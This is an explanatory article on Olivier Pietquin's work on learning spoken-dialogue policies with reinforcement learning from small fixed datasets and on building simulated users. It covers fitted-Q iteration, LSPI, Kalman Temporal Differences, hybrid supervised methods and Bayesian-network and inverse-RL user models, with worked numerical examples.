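# Olivier Pietquin on learning dialogue policies from fixed data and simulating users

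## What problem was Pietquin trying to solve?

A spoken dialogue system is a program that talks with a person to help them complete a task, such as booking a train ticket or finding a restaurant. Around 2010, the machine-learning researcher Olivier Pietquin studied how such a system can learn what to say next when recorded conversations are scarce. He did this work with Matthieu Geist, Senthilkumar Chandramohan and others at the Metz campus of Supélec, a French engineering school.

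Pietquin took his doctorate in Mons, Belgium, and was a professor in France before he joined DeepMind in 2016, according to his Earth Species Project staff page, *Olivier Pietquin*. He later became Google Brain's first hire in France and led research there on reinforcement learning and speech. He is on leave from a chair at the University of Lille and spent a year at the language-model company Cohere, ending in December 2024, according to his career listing on The Org, also titled *Olivier Pietquin*. Earth Species Project, a non-profit that applies machine learning to animal communication, lists him as AI Research Director and Visiting Faculty.

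Part of the money for the dialogue research came from CLASSiC (Computational Learning in Adaptive Systems for Spoken Conversation), a three-year European Union project that began in March 2008. According to the project description on CORDIS, the EU's research database, existing systems were widely deployed but limited, and they broke easily when the application or the surroundings changed. The partners, coordinated from Edinburgh, proposed to model the whole chain from speech recognition to speech output as one statistical process. Pietquin was first author of *D6.5 Annotated Data Archive* (Pietquin, Hastie and colleagues, 2011), which documents the project's archive of annotated dialogues.

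### Dialogue as a series of decisions

In a spoken dialogue system, one program turns sound into words, and another turns the words into dialogue acts. A dialogue act is the intention behind one turn, such as asking for a price range or confirming a location. The dialogue manager then picks the system's next dialogue act by following a rule called a policy, which designers usually wrote by hand. Pietquin, in *Optimising Spoken Dialogue Strategies within the Reinforcement Learning Paradigm* (2008), objected that every new task required another round of coding, prototyping and user testing, and that nobody could guarantee a near-optimal result. Singh, Litman and colleagues, in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2000), counted 2⁴² possible policies, more than four trillion, for NJFun, a telephone guide to activities in New Jersey. A conventional experiment with human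 users compares only a handful of policies.

A program also can't copy good examples, because there are none. Pietquin observed that people who have just finished a dialogue can usually say what annoyed them, but not what the perfect sequence of exchanges would have been. Reinforcement learning needs only a score. The learner tries actions, receives rewards and works out which choices lead to the highest total. In 1997, Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert, then at AT&T, were the first to frame dialogue this way, as a Markov decision process.

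A Markov decision process has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward for each move, and a discount factor. The task used in the Supélec group's papers illustrates each part. *Sample Efficient On-Line Learning of Optimal Dialogue Policies with Kalman Temporal Differences* (Pietquin, Geist and Chandramohan, 2011) describes a version in which the system recommends a restaurant. It must first fill three slots, which are pieces of information it has to obtain from the user: location, cuisine and price range.

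The dialogue state is the system's summary of the conversation so far. In the restaurant task, it consists of three numbers between 0 and 1, one per slot. Each number is the average of the speech recogniser's confidence when the user filled the slot and its confidence when the user confirmed it. A state of (0.9, 0.8, 0) would mean that the system has fairly reliable values for the location and cuisine but no information about the price.

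The system has 13 actions. It can ask for any of the three slots or ask the user directly to confirm any of them. It can also confirm one slot in passing while asking for another, which gives six combinations. The last action ends the dialogue by proposing a restaurant.

The reward is 0 for every action except closing the dialogue, when the system receives 25 for each correct slot, −75 for each wrong one and −300 for each empty one. Three correct slots give 75, two correct and one wrong give −25, and two correct and one empty give −250. The discount factor γ is 0.95, so a reward shrinks by 5% for each turn before it arrives. Three correct slots after four discounted turns are therefore worth 75 × 0.95⁴, or about 61.

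Discounting is the only part of this scheme that favours shorter dialogues, and it does so only when the final reward is positive. A penalty shrinks the longer the system delays it, so a loss of 250 postponed by a hundred turns counts as about −1.5. A system that never closes the dialogue scores 0, which is better than closing with one slot empty. In their tests, Pietquin and colleagues cut off dialogues after 100 turns and took an average score of 0 as a sign that the policy had not learned to stop.

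A dialogue policy, written π, is the rule that picks the system's next dialogue act from the dialogue state. To compare policies one needs to know what an action is worth once its consequences have played out, and the Q-function supplies this. It is the expected discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards:

Qπ(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, take a, then follow π]

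The best possible policy has a Q-function of its own, Q∗, and whoever knows Q∗ has solved the problem: in each state, take the action with the highest value. Q∗ also satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which ties the value of one turn to the value of the next:

Q∗(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max_b Q∗(s′, b)]

Here s′ is the next state, R is the immediate reward, and b ranges over the actions available in s′. Suppose the system is certain of the location and the cuisine but has only a 60% chance of having heard the price range correctly. Closing at once earns, on average, 50 + 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 75 = 35. Asking for confirmation takes an extra turn. If the price was right, the system then closes for about 71. If it was wrong, the system asks again, hears correctly and closes one turn later for about 68. The average is roughly 70, twice what closing at once earns.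 With these rewards, the system should skip the confirmation only if its chance of being right exceeds about 96%. A designer would struggle to guess that threshold, which depends on the quality of the recogniser and on how heavily γ discounts later rewards.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the conversation got there. Pietquin gave the example of a train-booking system whose state records only whether the departure city, the arrival city and the time are known. Treating this as a Markov decision process requires assuming that users behave the same regardless of the order in which the slots were filled. He called such assumptions strong but thought the results satisfactory. A designer can weaken the assumptions by including some of the history in the state, but the system then has more states to learn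 about.

Recognition errors also fit the model poorly, because the system observes only the recogniser's output, not what the user meant. A partially observable Markov decision process suits speech better because it keeps a probability for every possible situation instead of assuming a single one, but it required a great deal of computation at the time. The Supélec restaurant task uses the simpler model and represents uncertainty with the three confidence values.

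The designer also decides how to set the rewards. The PARADISE method, which Marilyn Walker and colleagues introduced in 1997, derives them from users by fitting a weighted sum of task success, dialogue length and recognition errors to satisfaction ratings. Pietquin and colleagues instead chose the values 25, −75 and −300 themselves. Frampton and Lemon (2009), in *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, found that most researchers likewise rewarded task completion and brevity with weights chosen more or less ad hoc. An "optimal" policy in this literature is optimal for the stated reward, and users might not prefer it.

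### Why the data ran short

A computer could calculate Q∗ directly if the transition probabilities were known, but they are unknown because they describe how people respond and the errors the recogniser makes. The system therefore has to learn from experience. Each piece of experience, called a transition, records one system turn as the state, the action, the reward and the next state.

Early results suggested that a system would need a very large number of dialogues to learn a policy. Pietquin and colleagues report that Levin's group needed more than 700,000 to learn the optimal policy for a three-slot database task. They take the figure from Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert's *Using Markov decision process for learning dialogue strategies* (1998) and their fuller journal account, *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000). No laboratory could recruit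 people for that many conversations, and Levin's group used a program to play the user instead.

But 700,000 is the number of dialogues one early algorithm used, and a better algorithm might need far fewer. The task was a flight-information system, which had visited just 111 states by the end of training, according to Frampton and Lemon. That is more than 6,000 dialogues for every state. Much of the need for data must have come from the learning method, a Monte Carlo algorithm, which estimates values by averaging the total rewards of many sampled dialogues. Pietquin and colleagues complained that researchers published learning curves to show that one method beat another, but seldom asked how many dialogues a method needed. They thought this was probably because Levin's example had encouraged everyone to build simulators instead.

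Even less extreme estimates called for more data than was available. Lemon and Pietquin (2007), in *Machine Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, a short review of the field, put the usual requirement at tens of thousands of dialogues. The largest corpus of human-machine dialogues then available, COMMUNICATOR, covered flight booking with few user constraints, and its original annotations were not entirely consistent. A corpus also contains only what the recorded system did, so it may not include the best strategy. Each dialogue needs a reward as well. In the restaurant task, somebody must know which restaurant the user wanted before a slot can count as correct, and Lemon and Pietquin considered it vital that new corpora include such reward annotations.

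Letting the system practise on the public was not a good solution, because a learner has to try actions whose value it does not yet know, and many of them will seem incoherent to callers. Singh and colleagues nevertheless trained NJFun on real people by simplifying the problem. They reduced the state to a few features, fixed the system's behaviour where the right action seemed obvious, and allowed random choices only between actions that a caller would find sensible. Task completion improved. But a system trained this way learns only part of a policy, mainly when to let the user lead and when to confirm, and the designer writes the rest by hand.

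### Few real dialogues or many artificial ones

By the time of his 2008 chapter, Pietquin regarded simulation as the established solution. He concluded that it was necessary because a recorded data set was unlikely to contain every possible transition. A simulated user is a program that plays the human side of the conversation. Researchers train it on a small corpus, or set its probabilities by judgement, and then let the dialogue manager interact with it for as long as learning takes. The simulated user can lead the system into situations that no recording contains. It usually exchanges dialogue acts with the system rather than sound or sentences, because many different sentences express the same intention and the policy should treat them alike.

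A policy trained on a simulated user is suited to that user. If the simulator answers more cooperatively than people do, or never simulates a change of mind, the learner will exploit this, and its score will not reveal the mistake. Levin's group ran this risk. Frampton and Lemon point out that the corpus could supply only some of the simulator's probabilities and that the researchers set the others by intuition. The group then tested the learned strategy on the same simulator used to train it, and never on real users. Lemon and Pietquin had already called it an open question whether success in simulation predicts success with people, and other researchers had found that the learned policy changes with the simulator.

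Three years after the chapter, Pietquin's emphasis had shifted. In *Sample-efficient batch reinforcement learning for dialogue management optimization*, Pietquin, Geist and colleagues (2011) treat the simulator as a source of additional modelling errors and propose learning from a few hundred recorded dialogues instead. This is batch learning, now usually called offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy is learned from a fixed set of transitions without new interaction. The algorithm must be sample-efficient, meaning that it needs few transitions or dialogues to reach a good policy. It must also learn off-policy, that is, learn about one policy from conversations conducted by another, because the recordings come from the simple, hand-written system that was running at the time.

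The second demand set Supélec's work apart from its closest competitors. In 2010 Milica Gašić, Filip Jurčíček and colleagues had also published algorithms that needed little data, but theirs learned on-policy, from the behaviour of the policy being revised. Users therefore saw every change, including the bad early ones, and Pietquin and colleagues argued that such methods still needed a simulator to run safely.

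Pietquin's group conceded that no algorithm can learn from recordings what to do in situations unlike any turn in the data, so the recorded system must have varied its behaviour somewhat. The group also still used a simulated user to generate the dialogues for the restaurant experiments, because only a simulator allowed it to test each learned policy often enough for meaningful statistics. Its argument was about what a finished system should depend on, and there batch learning had a real advantage because recorded conversations, whatever their flaws, involve real people rather than a model of them.

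Another possible answer was to transfer a dialogue policy from one task to another. The 2011 conference paper opens by stating that this cannot be done, which is why designers must start afresh each time, but that claim did not last long. In a 2017 talk at SwissText, Verena Rieser, another dialogue researcher, looked back on the problem of scarce data. Her slides listed simulation and faster-converging algorithms, crediting Pietquin for the latter, but also transfer between domains, with work from 2013 and 2014.

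### The 2012 book

*Data-Driven Methods for Adaptive Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lemon and Pietquin, 2012) covers both routes. The book grew out of a special session on machine learning for adaptive dialogue systems that its two editors chaired at Interspeech 2009. Its library description begins with the CLASSiC project, and many of the contributors were researchers connected with that project.

The nine chapters of the Lemon and Pietquin volume cover more than the dialogue manager. After Oliver Lemon's introduction, Rieser and Lemon discuss how to develop dialogue managers from limited data. Other chapters deal with language understanding, partially observable models, language generation, evaluation and industrial systems. Pietquin wrote the fourth chapter, on user simulation, with Simon Keizer, Stéphane Rossignol and Chandramohan, a year after he had argued that a system could learn its policy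 without a simulated user. He alone wrote the last chapter, on conclusions and future research directions.

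## How can a policy be learned from a fixed set of dialogues?

According to the 2011 journal article *Sample-efficient batch reinforcement learning for dialogue management optimization*, a few hundred dialogues are enough to learn a good policy, even when the system followed quite a simple strategy in them. Chandramohan, Geist and Pietquin (2010) described two such batch algorithms in full in *Sparse Approximate Dynamic Programming for Dialog Management* and tested them on the restaurant task.

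Both algorithms start from a list of N recorded transitions. The confidence values in the dialogue state vary continuously, so no table can hold a separate Q-value for every state. The algorithms instead approximate the Q-function by a weighted sum of p features:

Q̂(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θₚφₚ(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a)

The features φ are fixed functions of the state and the action, and learning consists of finding the p weights θ.

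### Fitted-Q iteration

Fitted-Q iteration turns the Bellman equation into a series of ordinary regressions. It begins with arbitrary weights, for example all zero. In each round k it computes a target for every recorded transition j, using the weights from the round before:

yⱼ = rⱼ + γ max_b θₖ₋₁ᵀφ(s′ⱼ, b)

This is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with one recorded turn in place of the average over possible next states. If the turn closed the dialogue, there is no next state and the target is just the reward. A least-squares fit then gives the new weights, with φⱼ short for φ(sⱼ, aⱼ):

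θₖ = (Σⱼ φⱼφⱼᵀ)⁻¹ Σⱼ φⱼyⱼ

The rounds continue until the weights hardly change.

An invented log of four transitions shows what this achieves. In two dialogues the system had filled all three slots but had not confirmed the price range, and it closed. One of these earned 75 and the other −25, because the price was wrong. In a third dialogue the system confirmed the price first, which earned 0, and then closed for 75. With one feature for each combination of state and action, the least-squares fit is just an average:

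| Round | Close, price unconfirmed | Confirm the price | Close, price confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| 2 | 25 | 71.25 | 75 |

After one round, closing at once still looks best. In the second round, the 75 from the next turn is multiplied by 0.95, so confirming becomes worth 71.25. The learned policy therefore confirms, whereas a program that imitated the log would have closed, because the logged strategy did so in two cases out of three.

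### Least-squares policy iteration

Least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), which Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr introduced in 2003, alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. To evaluate a policy π, it replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with the action that π would take in the next state. The equation is then linear in the weights, and a single calculation solves it:

θ = (Σⱼ φⱼ(φⱼ − γφ(s′ⱼ, π(s′ⱼ)))ᵀ)⁻¹ Σⱼ φⱼrⱼ

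The improved policy takes the action with the highest θᵀφ(s, a) in each state, and the algorithm evaluates that policy next. In the invented log, LSPI could start from the policy "always close". One evaluation gives values of 25, 71.25 and 75, and the improved policy chooses to confirm. The recordings are enough to evaluate a policy that never conducted a conversation, provided they contain the actions it would choose.

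Fitted-Q iteration takes less computation per round than LSPI. The matrix it inverts depends only on the recorded states and actions, so the program inverts it once, and each round then needs on the order of p² operations. In LSPI the matrix also depends on the policy π, so the program must invert it again each time the policy changes, which takes on the order of p³ operations. With p = 351 features, that is about 123,000 operations for fitted-Q iteration and 43 million for LSPI. These counts leave out the pass through the recorded transitions that both algorithms make in every round, so their running times differ by less than this ratio.

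Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the best policy. Chandramohan and colleagues assume that each round of computing targets and fitting them brings the weights closer to a fixed point, but this may not hold for a least-squares fit. In their experiments with learned features, the weights diverged until the researchers added a constant feature.

### Letting the data choose the features

Lihong Li, Suhrid Balakrishnan and Jason Williams had already used LSPI for dialogue in 2009, together with a method for discarding unhelpful features. Chandramohan and colleagues objected that the features in that work were the state variables themselves. An increase in confidence from 0 to 0.5 must then add as much value as an increase from 0.5 to 1. But a policy needs to tell a doubtful slot from a safe one.

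Their alternative was Gaussian bumps, each of which responds to states near its centre. The hand-picked version puts centres at 0, 0.5 and 1 for each of the three slots. This gives 27 combinations, which are repeated for each of the 13 actions to make 351 features. The scheme does not scale, since twelve slots would need 531,441 centres per action.

The kernel dictionary instead chooses the centres from the recordings. A kernel K(z, z̃) measures how similar two state-action pairs are, and each pair z̃ in the dictionary supplies one feature, K(z, z̃). The program goes through the recorded pairs in order and asks whether the features already chosen can approximately reproduce the new one. Mathematically, it computes

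δ = min_w ‖ϕ(z) − Σᵢ wᵢϕ(z̃ᵢ)‖²

where ϕ(z) is the vector that the kernel implicitly assigns to z. The program never has to write this vector out, because δ depends only on values of K. If δ is below a threshold ν, the pair is redundant and the program skips it. Otherwise the pair joins the dictionary.

With a single pair in the dictionary and a Gaussian kernel, δ is 1 − K². The paper uses a kernel width of 0.25 and ν = 0.7. At these settings, assuming the kernel compares only the states, a second pair with the same action would enter the dictionary if its state were more than about 0.27 from the first pair's state. A higher ν gives a smaller dictionary and a coarser approximation.

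Building the dictionary doesn't require rewards, so for fitted-Q iteration it is built once, before learning. LSPI needs a new dictionary in every round, because the actions it considers in the next states change with the policy. Successive weights therefore could not be compared to decide when to stop, so sparse LSPI was ended after 30 rounds.

### The 2010 experiment

Chandramohan and colleagues generated the data by running 56,485 dialogues between a simulated user and a system that chose its action at random 90% of the time. In the remaining turns, the system followed a hand-written policy that filled every slot and then closed the dialogue, regardless of confidence. The dialogues contained 393,896 transitions, or about seven turns each. The researchers divided them into eight sets and trained on between 1,000 and 50,000 transitions (roughly 140 to 7,200 dialogues). They tested each setting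 on 200 new simulated dialogues.

All the learned policies did significantly better than the hand-written one. A few thousand transitions, or roughly 300 to 700 dialogues at seven turns per dialogue, were enough for fairly good policies. Below 1,000 transitions the weights did not converge. With hand-picked features, fitted-Q iteration and LSPI performed almost identically, though *Optimizing Spoken Dialogue Management with Fitted Value Iteration* (2010), a companion paper by the same three researchers, reports a small advantage for fitted-Q.

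The learned features performed almost as well as the hand-picked ones, and sparse LSPI did worse than sparse fitted-Q. The dictionary was not much smaller than the hand-picked set of 351 features, with 367 features at ν = 0.7 and 306 at ν = 0.8. Its practical benefit is that nobody has to design the features, which matters more for tasks where a regular grid is impossible.

### Kalman Temporal Differences

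The following year Pietquin and colleagues compared both batch methods with Q-learning, a standard online algorithm, and with Kalman Temporal Differences (KTD), which Geist and Pietquin had developed. KTD processes each transition once, as it arrives. However, because it learns off-policy, a different, acceptable policy can talk to the users while KTD learns.

KTD treats the weights as a hidden quantity to be tracked, much as a radar system tracks an aircraft from noisy readings. The readings are the rewards. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward that the current weights predict for a turn:

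r̂ = Q̂(s, a) − γ max_b Q̂(s′, b)

When the actual reward r arrives, the algorithm corrects the weights in proportion to the error:

θ ← θ + K(r − r̂)

If the weights predict 60 for closing and the system receives 75, the error is 15. The Kalman gain K determines how much this error changes each weight. Q-learning uses one learning rate for all weights, which here started at 0.2 and halved every 10,000 turns. KTD computes K from a running estimate of how uncertain the weights are and how their errors are related, so one observation can correct several weights at once. KTD also assumes that the true weights drift slightly, which lets it follow a changing population of users.

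Every algorithm was trained eight times on up to 50,000 turns, and each policy was tested 50 times. KTD learned a near-optimal policy after about 500 turns, or 100 dialogues. Q-learning still had not matched the hand-written policy after 50,000 turns, or about 10,000 dialogues. Fitted-Q and LSPI ended slightly above KTD, probably because they use every transition many times, but they needed at least a few thousand turns to run. With 351 weights and less data than that, the matrices were too close to singular to invert reliably. Adding a correction term to LSPI made inversion possible but produced unstable policies.

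Pietquin and colleagues report that the batch methods learned quasi-optimal policies after 5,000 to 10,000 turns, which they convert to 1,000 to 2,000 dialogues. This seems to contradict "a few hundred". Part of the gap comes from the conversion, which assumes about five turns per dialogue, the length of a dialogue conducted by a learned policy. If the training dialogues averaged seven turns, as in 2010, the same data would amount to 700 to 1,400 dialogues. The rest of the gap comes from how good the policy has to be. "A few hundred" is a fair description of how many dialogues the batch methods needed to beat a poor hand-written policy on this task. A near-optimal policy took closer to a thousand, and only KTD needed fewer.

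### How much the simulator helped

All these numbers come from training and testing with simulated users. Pietquin and colleagues said that they used simulation only for measurement and that the algorithms do not require it. They added that the simulator does not make the task easier, because the difficulty depends on the number of states and actions and on how well the recorded system explored them.

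The first part of this defence is sound, because the algorithms can take any list of transitions as input. The second part is harder to accept, because the simulated user in the 2010 experiment was a unigram model, one of the simplest kinds, whose responses don't depend on the earlier conversation. Such a user fits the Markov assumption far better than a person who gets annoyed at hearing the same question again.

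Exploration is the larger difficulty. A system that acts at random nine times out of ten gives the learner excellent data, but no company could use it to take calls. In the 2011 comparison, hand-written rules limited the random choices to reasonable actions. For example, the system could not confirm a slot it had never asked about. This would be more tolerable to callers, but most companies' recordings come from a fixed program that always does the same thing in the same situation.

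### Actions that nobody tried

With recordings of that kind, the maximum in the fitted-Q target can lead to a bad policy. Suppose that in the invented log the approximation assigns a value of 90 to asking for the location again after the price has been confirmed, although the system never did this. The maximum is then 90 instead of the 75 for closing. Confirming appears to be worth 85.5, and the learned policy asks a pointless question. An online learner would try the action and discover the mistake, but a batch learner can't, and always taking the maximum makes it systematically favor overestimates.

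Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2008) had faced a severe version of this problem in *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets*, which used 1,683 flight-booking dialogues between people and eight COMMUNICATOR systems. Their dialogue state had 1,282 features, the system could choose among 74 actions, and 61% of system turns occurred in a state that appeared only once.

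With simulated users, reinforcement learning alone scored 34.9 out of a possible 197, while a policy that only imitated the recordings scored 138.3. The reinforcement learning policy almost never chose the action taken in the recordings. It tended to begin with actions from the end of a dialogue, perhaps because the recorded systems had used them only when a conversation was going well.

The remedy was to make the value of an action depend on how often the data supported it:

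Q_hybrid(s, a) = S(s, a) × (Q(s, a) − u)

Here S is the estimated probability that the recorded systems would choose the action, and u is a low value assigned to unfamiliar situations. In the example above, suppose u is 0 and S is 0.9 for closing and 0.01 for the pointless question about the location. Closing then scores 67.5 and the question scores 0.9. The hybrid policy reached 140.3, only two points more than the imitating policy, although the two disagreed on about one action in four.

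These results are not fully comparable with Supélec's, because Henderson and colleagues used SARSA(λ), an algorithm designed for online learning. Chandramohan and colleagues criticised it for converging slowly, so the algorithm may explain some of the failure. But fitted-Q iteration does not protect against untried actions either. It worked on the restaurant task because there were only three confidence values and 13 actions, and exploring them largely at random left few gaps in the data.

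KTD at least measures the problem, since its uncertainty is highest where there are few observations. Jurčíček, Gašić and colleagues (2011), including Geist and Pietquin, acknowledge in the CLASSiC report *Online adaptation of dialogue systems* that a learned policy can be very far from optimal in such areas. They therefore steered the system towards these areas, which sped up learning on the restaurant task. But the system then experiments on its users again, which batch learning was supposed to avoid.

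### Larger systems and real people

Three slots is a small task. Pietquin and colleagues replied that a competing 12-slot system from Cambridge compressed its state to four dimensions before learning, so the two learning problems were similar in size. The group then moved to larger systems. In *Off-policy Learning in Large-scale POMDP-based Dialogue Systems*, Daubigney, Geist and Pietquin (2012) concede that off-policy methods usually fail to scale up, and replace the weighted sum of features with a small neural network. In *A Comprehensive Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dialogue Management Optimisation*, Daubigney, Geist and colleagues apply KTD to DIPPER, the dialogue manager behind the restaurant experiments, and to the Hidden Information State system, which keeps probabilities over many possible user goals. These results are stronger evidence for KTD, the online method, than for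 learning from a fixed set.

The best evidence from human users concerns the hybrid method. Henderson and colleagues report that 81.8% of users thought they had completed their task when their policy was transferred to a town-information system, compared with 67.6% for a hand-coded system. This comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of imitation. Jurčíček and colleagues also describe a success on a France Telecom appointment line that took more than 8,000 calls a month, but the algorithm there learned online and chose only among alternatives that the developers had written.

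Later work kept the batch algorithms but added safeguards. *Training Dialogue Systems with Human Advice* (2018) still rates LSPI and fitted-Q above their online counterparts, because updating all Q-values together avoids a known source of instability. It also considers safe behaviour essential for commercial release. In a doctoral thesis, Carrara (2019) developed a version of fitted-Q that maximises reward while keeping a separate measure of risk within a budget, and tested it on a dialogue task.

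According to the same thesis, pooled recordings produce a policy for an average user who may not resemble any particular caller. Laroche and Genevay (2017), in *The Negotiation Dialogue Game*, had found this problem in simulation. They trained fitted-Q policies on individual simulated users, then paired each policy with the other users, and performance varied strongly from one user to the next. A few hundred dialogues may be enough to learn about one kind of user but not about a varied public.

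With language models, the problem of untried actions is much larger, because the system chooses among all possible sentences instead of 13 dialogue acts. Implicit Language Q-Learning, which Charlie Snell and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns values from a fixed set of texts without taking a maximum over untried actions. It then uses those values to adjust the word probabilities of a model trained to imitate the same texts. As in Henderson's hybrid, the system chooses a continuation that is very unlikely given the data only if its estimated value is exceptionally high.

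## How did Pietquin build simulated users?

In *Statistical User Simulation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2012), a two-page position paper for a workshop in Montréal, Pietquin asked why anyone should still simulate users if a system can learn its policy from recorded dialogues. Researchers had first used simulated users to test systems before release and only later to train policies. Sample-efficient algorithms had since made simulated users less necessary for training.

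Pietquin still wanted simulation because people change their behaviour according to how well a system performs and what strategy it follows. The system should in turn adapt to them, a process he called co-adaptation. Recordings show how callers spoke to the old system, but they may speak differently to a better one.

Much of the paper consists of open questions. Pietquin wrote that simulators were "trainable but rarely trained", because a user's goal and state of mind do not appear in the data and are tricky to annotate. He asked whether simulators needed training at all and, if so, on what annotations. He also asked whether to judge a simulator by its statistical agreement with the data, its behaviour in new situations, the realism of whole conversations or the policies that a system learns from it. Building the best possible simulator requires a single criterion, which the field lacked.

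Pietquin proposed that a simulated user should make decisions to reach a goal naturally and efficiently, with the system's help. This would replace treating the user as a generator of dialogue acts driven by a large table of conditional probabilities. He had worked on both kinds of simulator.

### A user with a goal and a memory

Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, set out the requirements for a user model. Its responses should reflect the dialogue so far and the user's goal, memory and preferences. They should be consistent within a conversation but vary across the population, and the model must be simple enough to train on a small corpus. The unigram user in Supélec's 2010 experiment met only the last of these requirements well.

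In *Réseau bayésien pour un modèle d’utilisateur et un module de compréhension* (2005), Pietquin proposed a richer simulated user based on a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities of each variable depend only on the variables with arrows leading to it. *Training a BN-based user model for dialogue simulation with missing data* (Rossignol, Pietquin and Ianotto, 2011) describes one turn of such a user with five variables: the system's internal state s, its dialogue act a, the user's knowledge k of what has been said, the user's goal g and the user's reply u.

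The rules of probability allow them to write the joint distribution as a product of five factors, one for each variable. Before any simplification, the reply u may depend on all four of the other variables, the goal g on k, a and s, the knowledge k on a and s, and the system's act a on s. Two assumptions shorten the product. Users cannot look inside the system, so s drops out of the factors for u, g and k. And users change their goal only because of what they know about the dialogue, so a drops out of the factor for g:

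p(a, s, u, g, k) = p(u | g, k, a) p(g | k) p(k | a) p(a | s) p(s)

In an example from the paper, the simulated user wants the name, phone number and address of a restaurant that serves Italian food and beer. It has already told the system about the food and the beer. In the next turn the factors, read from right to left, work as follows:

| Factor | What it describes | In this turn |
|---|---|---|
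| p(s) | The system's internal state | The system has found no Italian restaurant |
| p(a \| s) | The dialogue policy | It reports that there is none |
| p(k \| a) | The update of the user's knowledge | The user now has this information |
| p(g \| k) | A possible change of goal | Indian food replaces Italian |
| p(u \| g, k, a) | The choice of reply | The user asks for an Indian alternative |

The dialogue system supplies p(s) and p(a | s), so the simulator needs only the other three factors. The formula covers a single turn, so the simulator must also carry k over from one turn to the next for the knowledge to grow.

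Later in the conversation, the system offers a place called The Parrot. The user asks for its phone number, then its address, and says goodbye without repeating a question, so the memory works. But the user is not fully consistent with its goal, which specified a restaurant, because The Parrot is a bar.

Leaving s out of the user's factors affects what the policy learns. Suppose the recogniser turns "Italian" into "Indian". A caller discovers the error only when the system's next act reveals it, for instance by asking for confirmation. A simulated user with access to s could correct the error at once, and a policy trained on that user would learn to skip confirmation.

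### Filling in what the annotators could not see

Rossignol and colleagues had 1,234 dialogues between people and a tourist-information system with 13 slots. The transcripts and annotations recorded both sides' dialogue acts. Experimenters can also assign a goal to each test user in advance. The user's knowledge is harder to determine because it depends on how the conversation unfolds. Researchers can guess at it afterwards, by hand or with a set of rules, but any errors carry over into the probabilities.

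Expectation-maximisation weights each possible belief by its probability instead of guessing one. In an invented example, a caller names a cuisine and, in the next turn, a price range. The caller may or may not have believed that the system had understood the cuisine. Under the current parameters, both are equally likely, and callers go on to the price 80% of the time with this belief and 20% of the time without it. The expectation step therefore counts the turn as 0.8 of a turn with the belief and 0.2 of a turn without. The maximisation step adds up these fractions over the corpus and computes new probabilities from the totals. The two steps alternate until the probabilities barely change.

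An expert can steer the result by adding imaginary observations, α, to the expected counts N∗ for each possible outcome:

θ = (N∗ + α) / Σ(N∗ + α)

If the fractions add up to ten turns with the belief, and the caller went on to the price in six of them, the estimate from the data alone is 60%. If an expert thinks 90% is right, counting that opinion as one imaginary turn raises the estimate to 63%, counting it as ten turns raises it to 75%, and counting it as ninety raises it to 87%.

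The researchers trained three versions this way, giving the expert almost no weight, a reasonable weight or a heavy weight. They generated 1,000 dialogues from each and from three other networks, one hand-coded and two trained on estimated knowledge. The version with the heavy expert weight came closest to the recorded dialogues on three of four measures, so the corpus improved on the expert's probabilities but could not replace them.

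Even a well-trained network of this kind is limited in modelling co-adaptation, because its probabilities stay the same when the dialogue policy changes. If a new system asks a type of question that hardly occurs in the corpus, the simulated user's reply is based on the expert's imaginary observations or on almost no data.

### Inferring what users want

In *User simulation in dialogue systems using inverse reinforcement learning*, Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues (2011) treated the user, rather than the dialogue system, as the decision-maker in a Markov decision process. The dialogue system became the environment to which the user responds. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an agent's observed behaviour the reward it seems to pursue.

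The same group spelled out this process for the three-slot restaurant task the following year, in *Clustering Behaviors Of Spoken Dialogue Systems Users* (Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues, 2012). The user's state consists of the system's last act and the status of each slot, which the user may not have mentioned, may have provided or may have confirmed. The user can stay silent, give one value or all of them, confirm, negate or hang up. What happens next depends on the system. Only the reward is unknown, and the researchers assume that it is a weighted sum of features of the state:

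R(s) = θᵀφ(s)

The expected discounted total reward of a user who follows policy π is then θᵀμ, where

μ = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … | π]

The vector μ measures how often and how early a user encounters each feature. It does not depend on the weights, so researchers can estimate it from recorded dialogues without knowing the reward.

The 2011 method draws on apprenticeship learning, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng introduced in 2004. Their algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstrators score better than every policy found so far. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for those weights, and the search for weights repeats with this policy included. The algorithm stops when some policy has nearly the same μ as the demonstrators. For dialogue, the method produces a simulated user and a reward. When the system changes, the designer can keep the reward and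 use it to retrain the simulated user.

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, however. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. This does little harm for pure imitation, because if the distance between the two μ vectors is at most ε, the simulated user's total reward differs from the callers' by at most ε for any weight vector of length 1 or less. Chandramohan and colleagues described their task as imitation, so they did not need the true reward.

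The guarantee holds only for the system in the recordings. Callers who answered one question at a time may have wanted a short conversation but found that the system ignored extra information, or they may have liked being led. A reward for short conversations and a reward for being led would both fit the corpus. But if a new system began by asking for everything at once, the first would predict a full answer and the second a hesitant one. The ambiguity is therefore worst with new systems, which is where Pietquin wanted to use simulated users. Recordings of the same people with several systems would reduce it.

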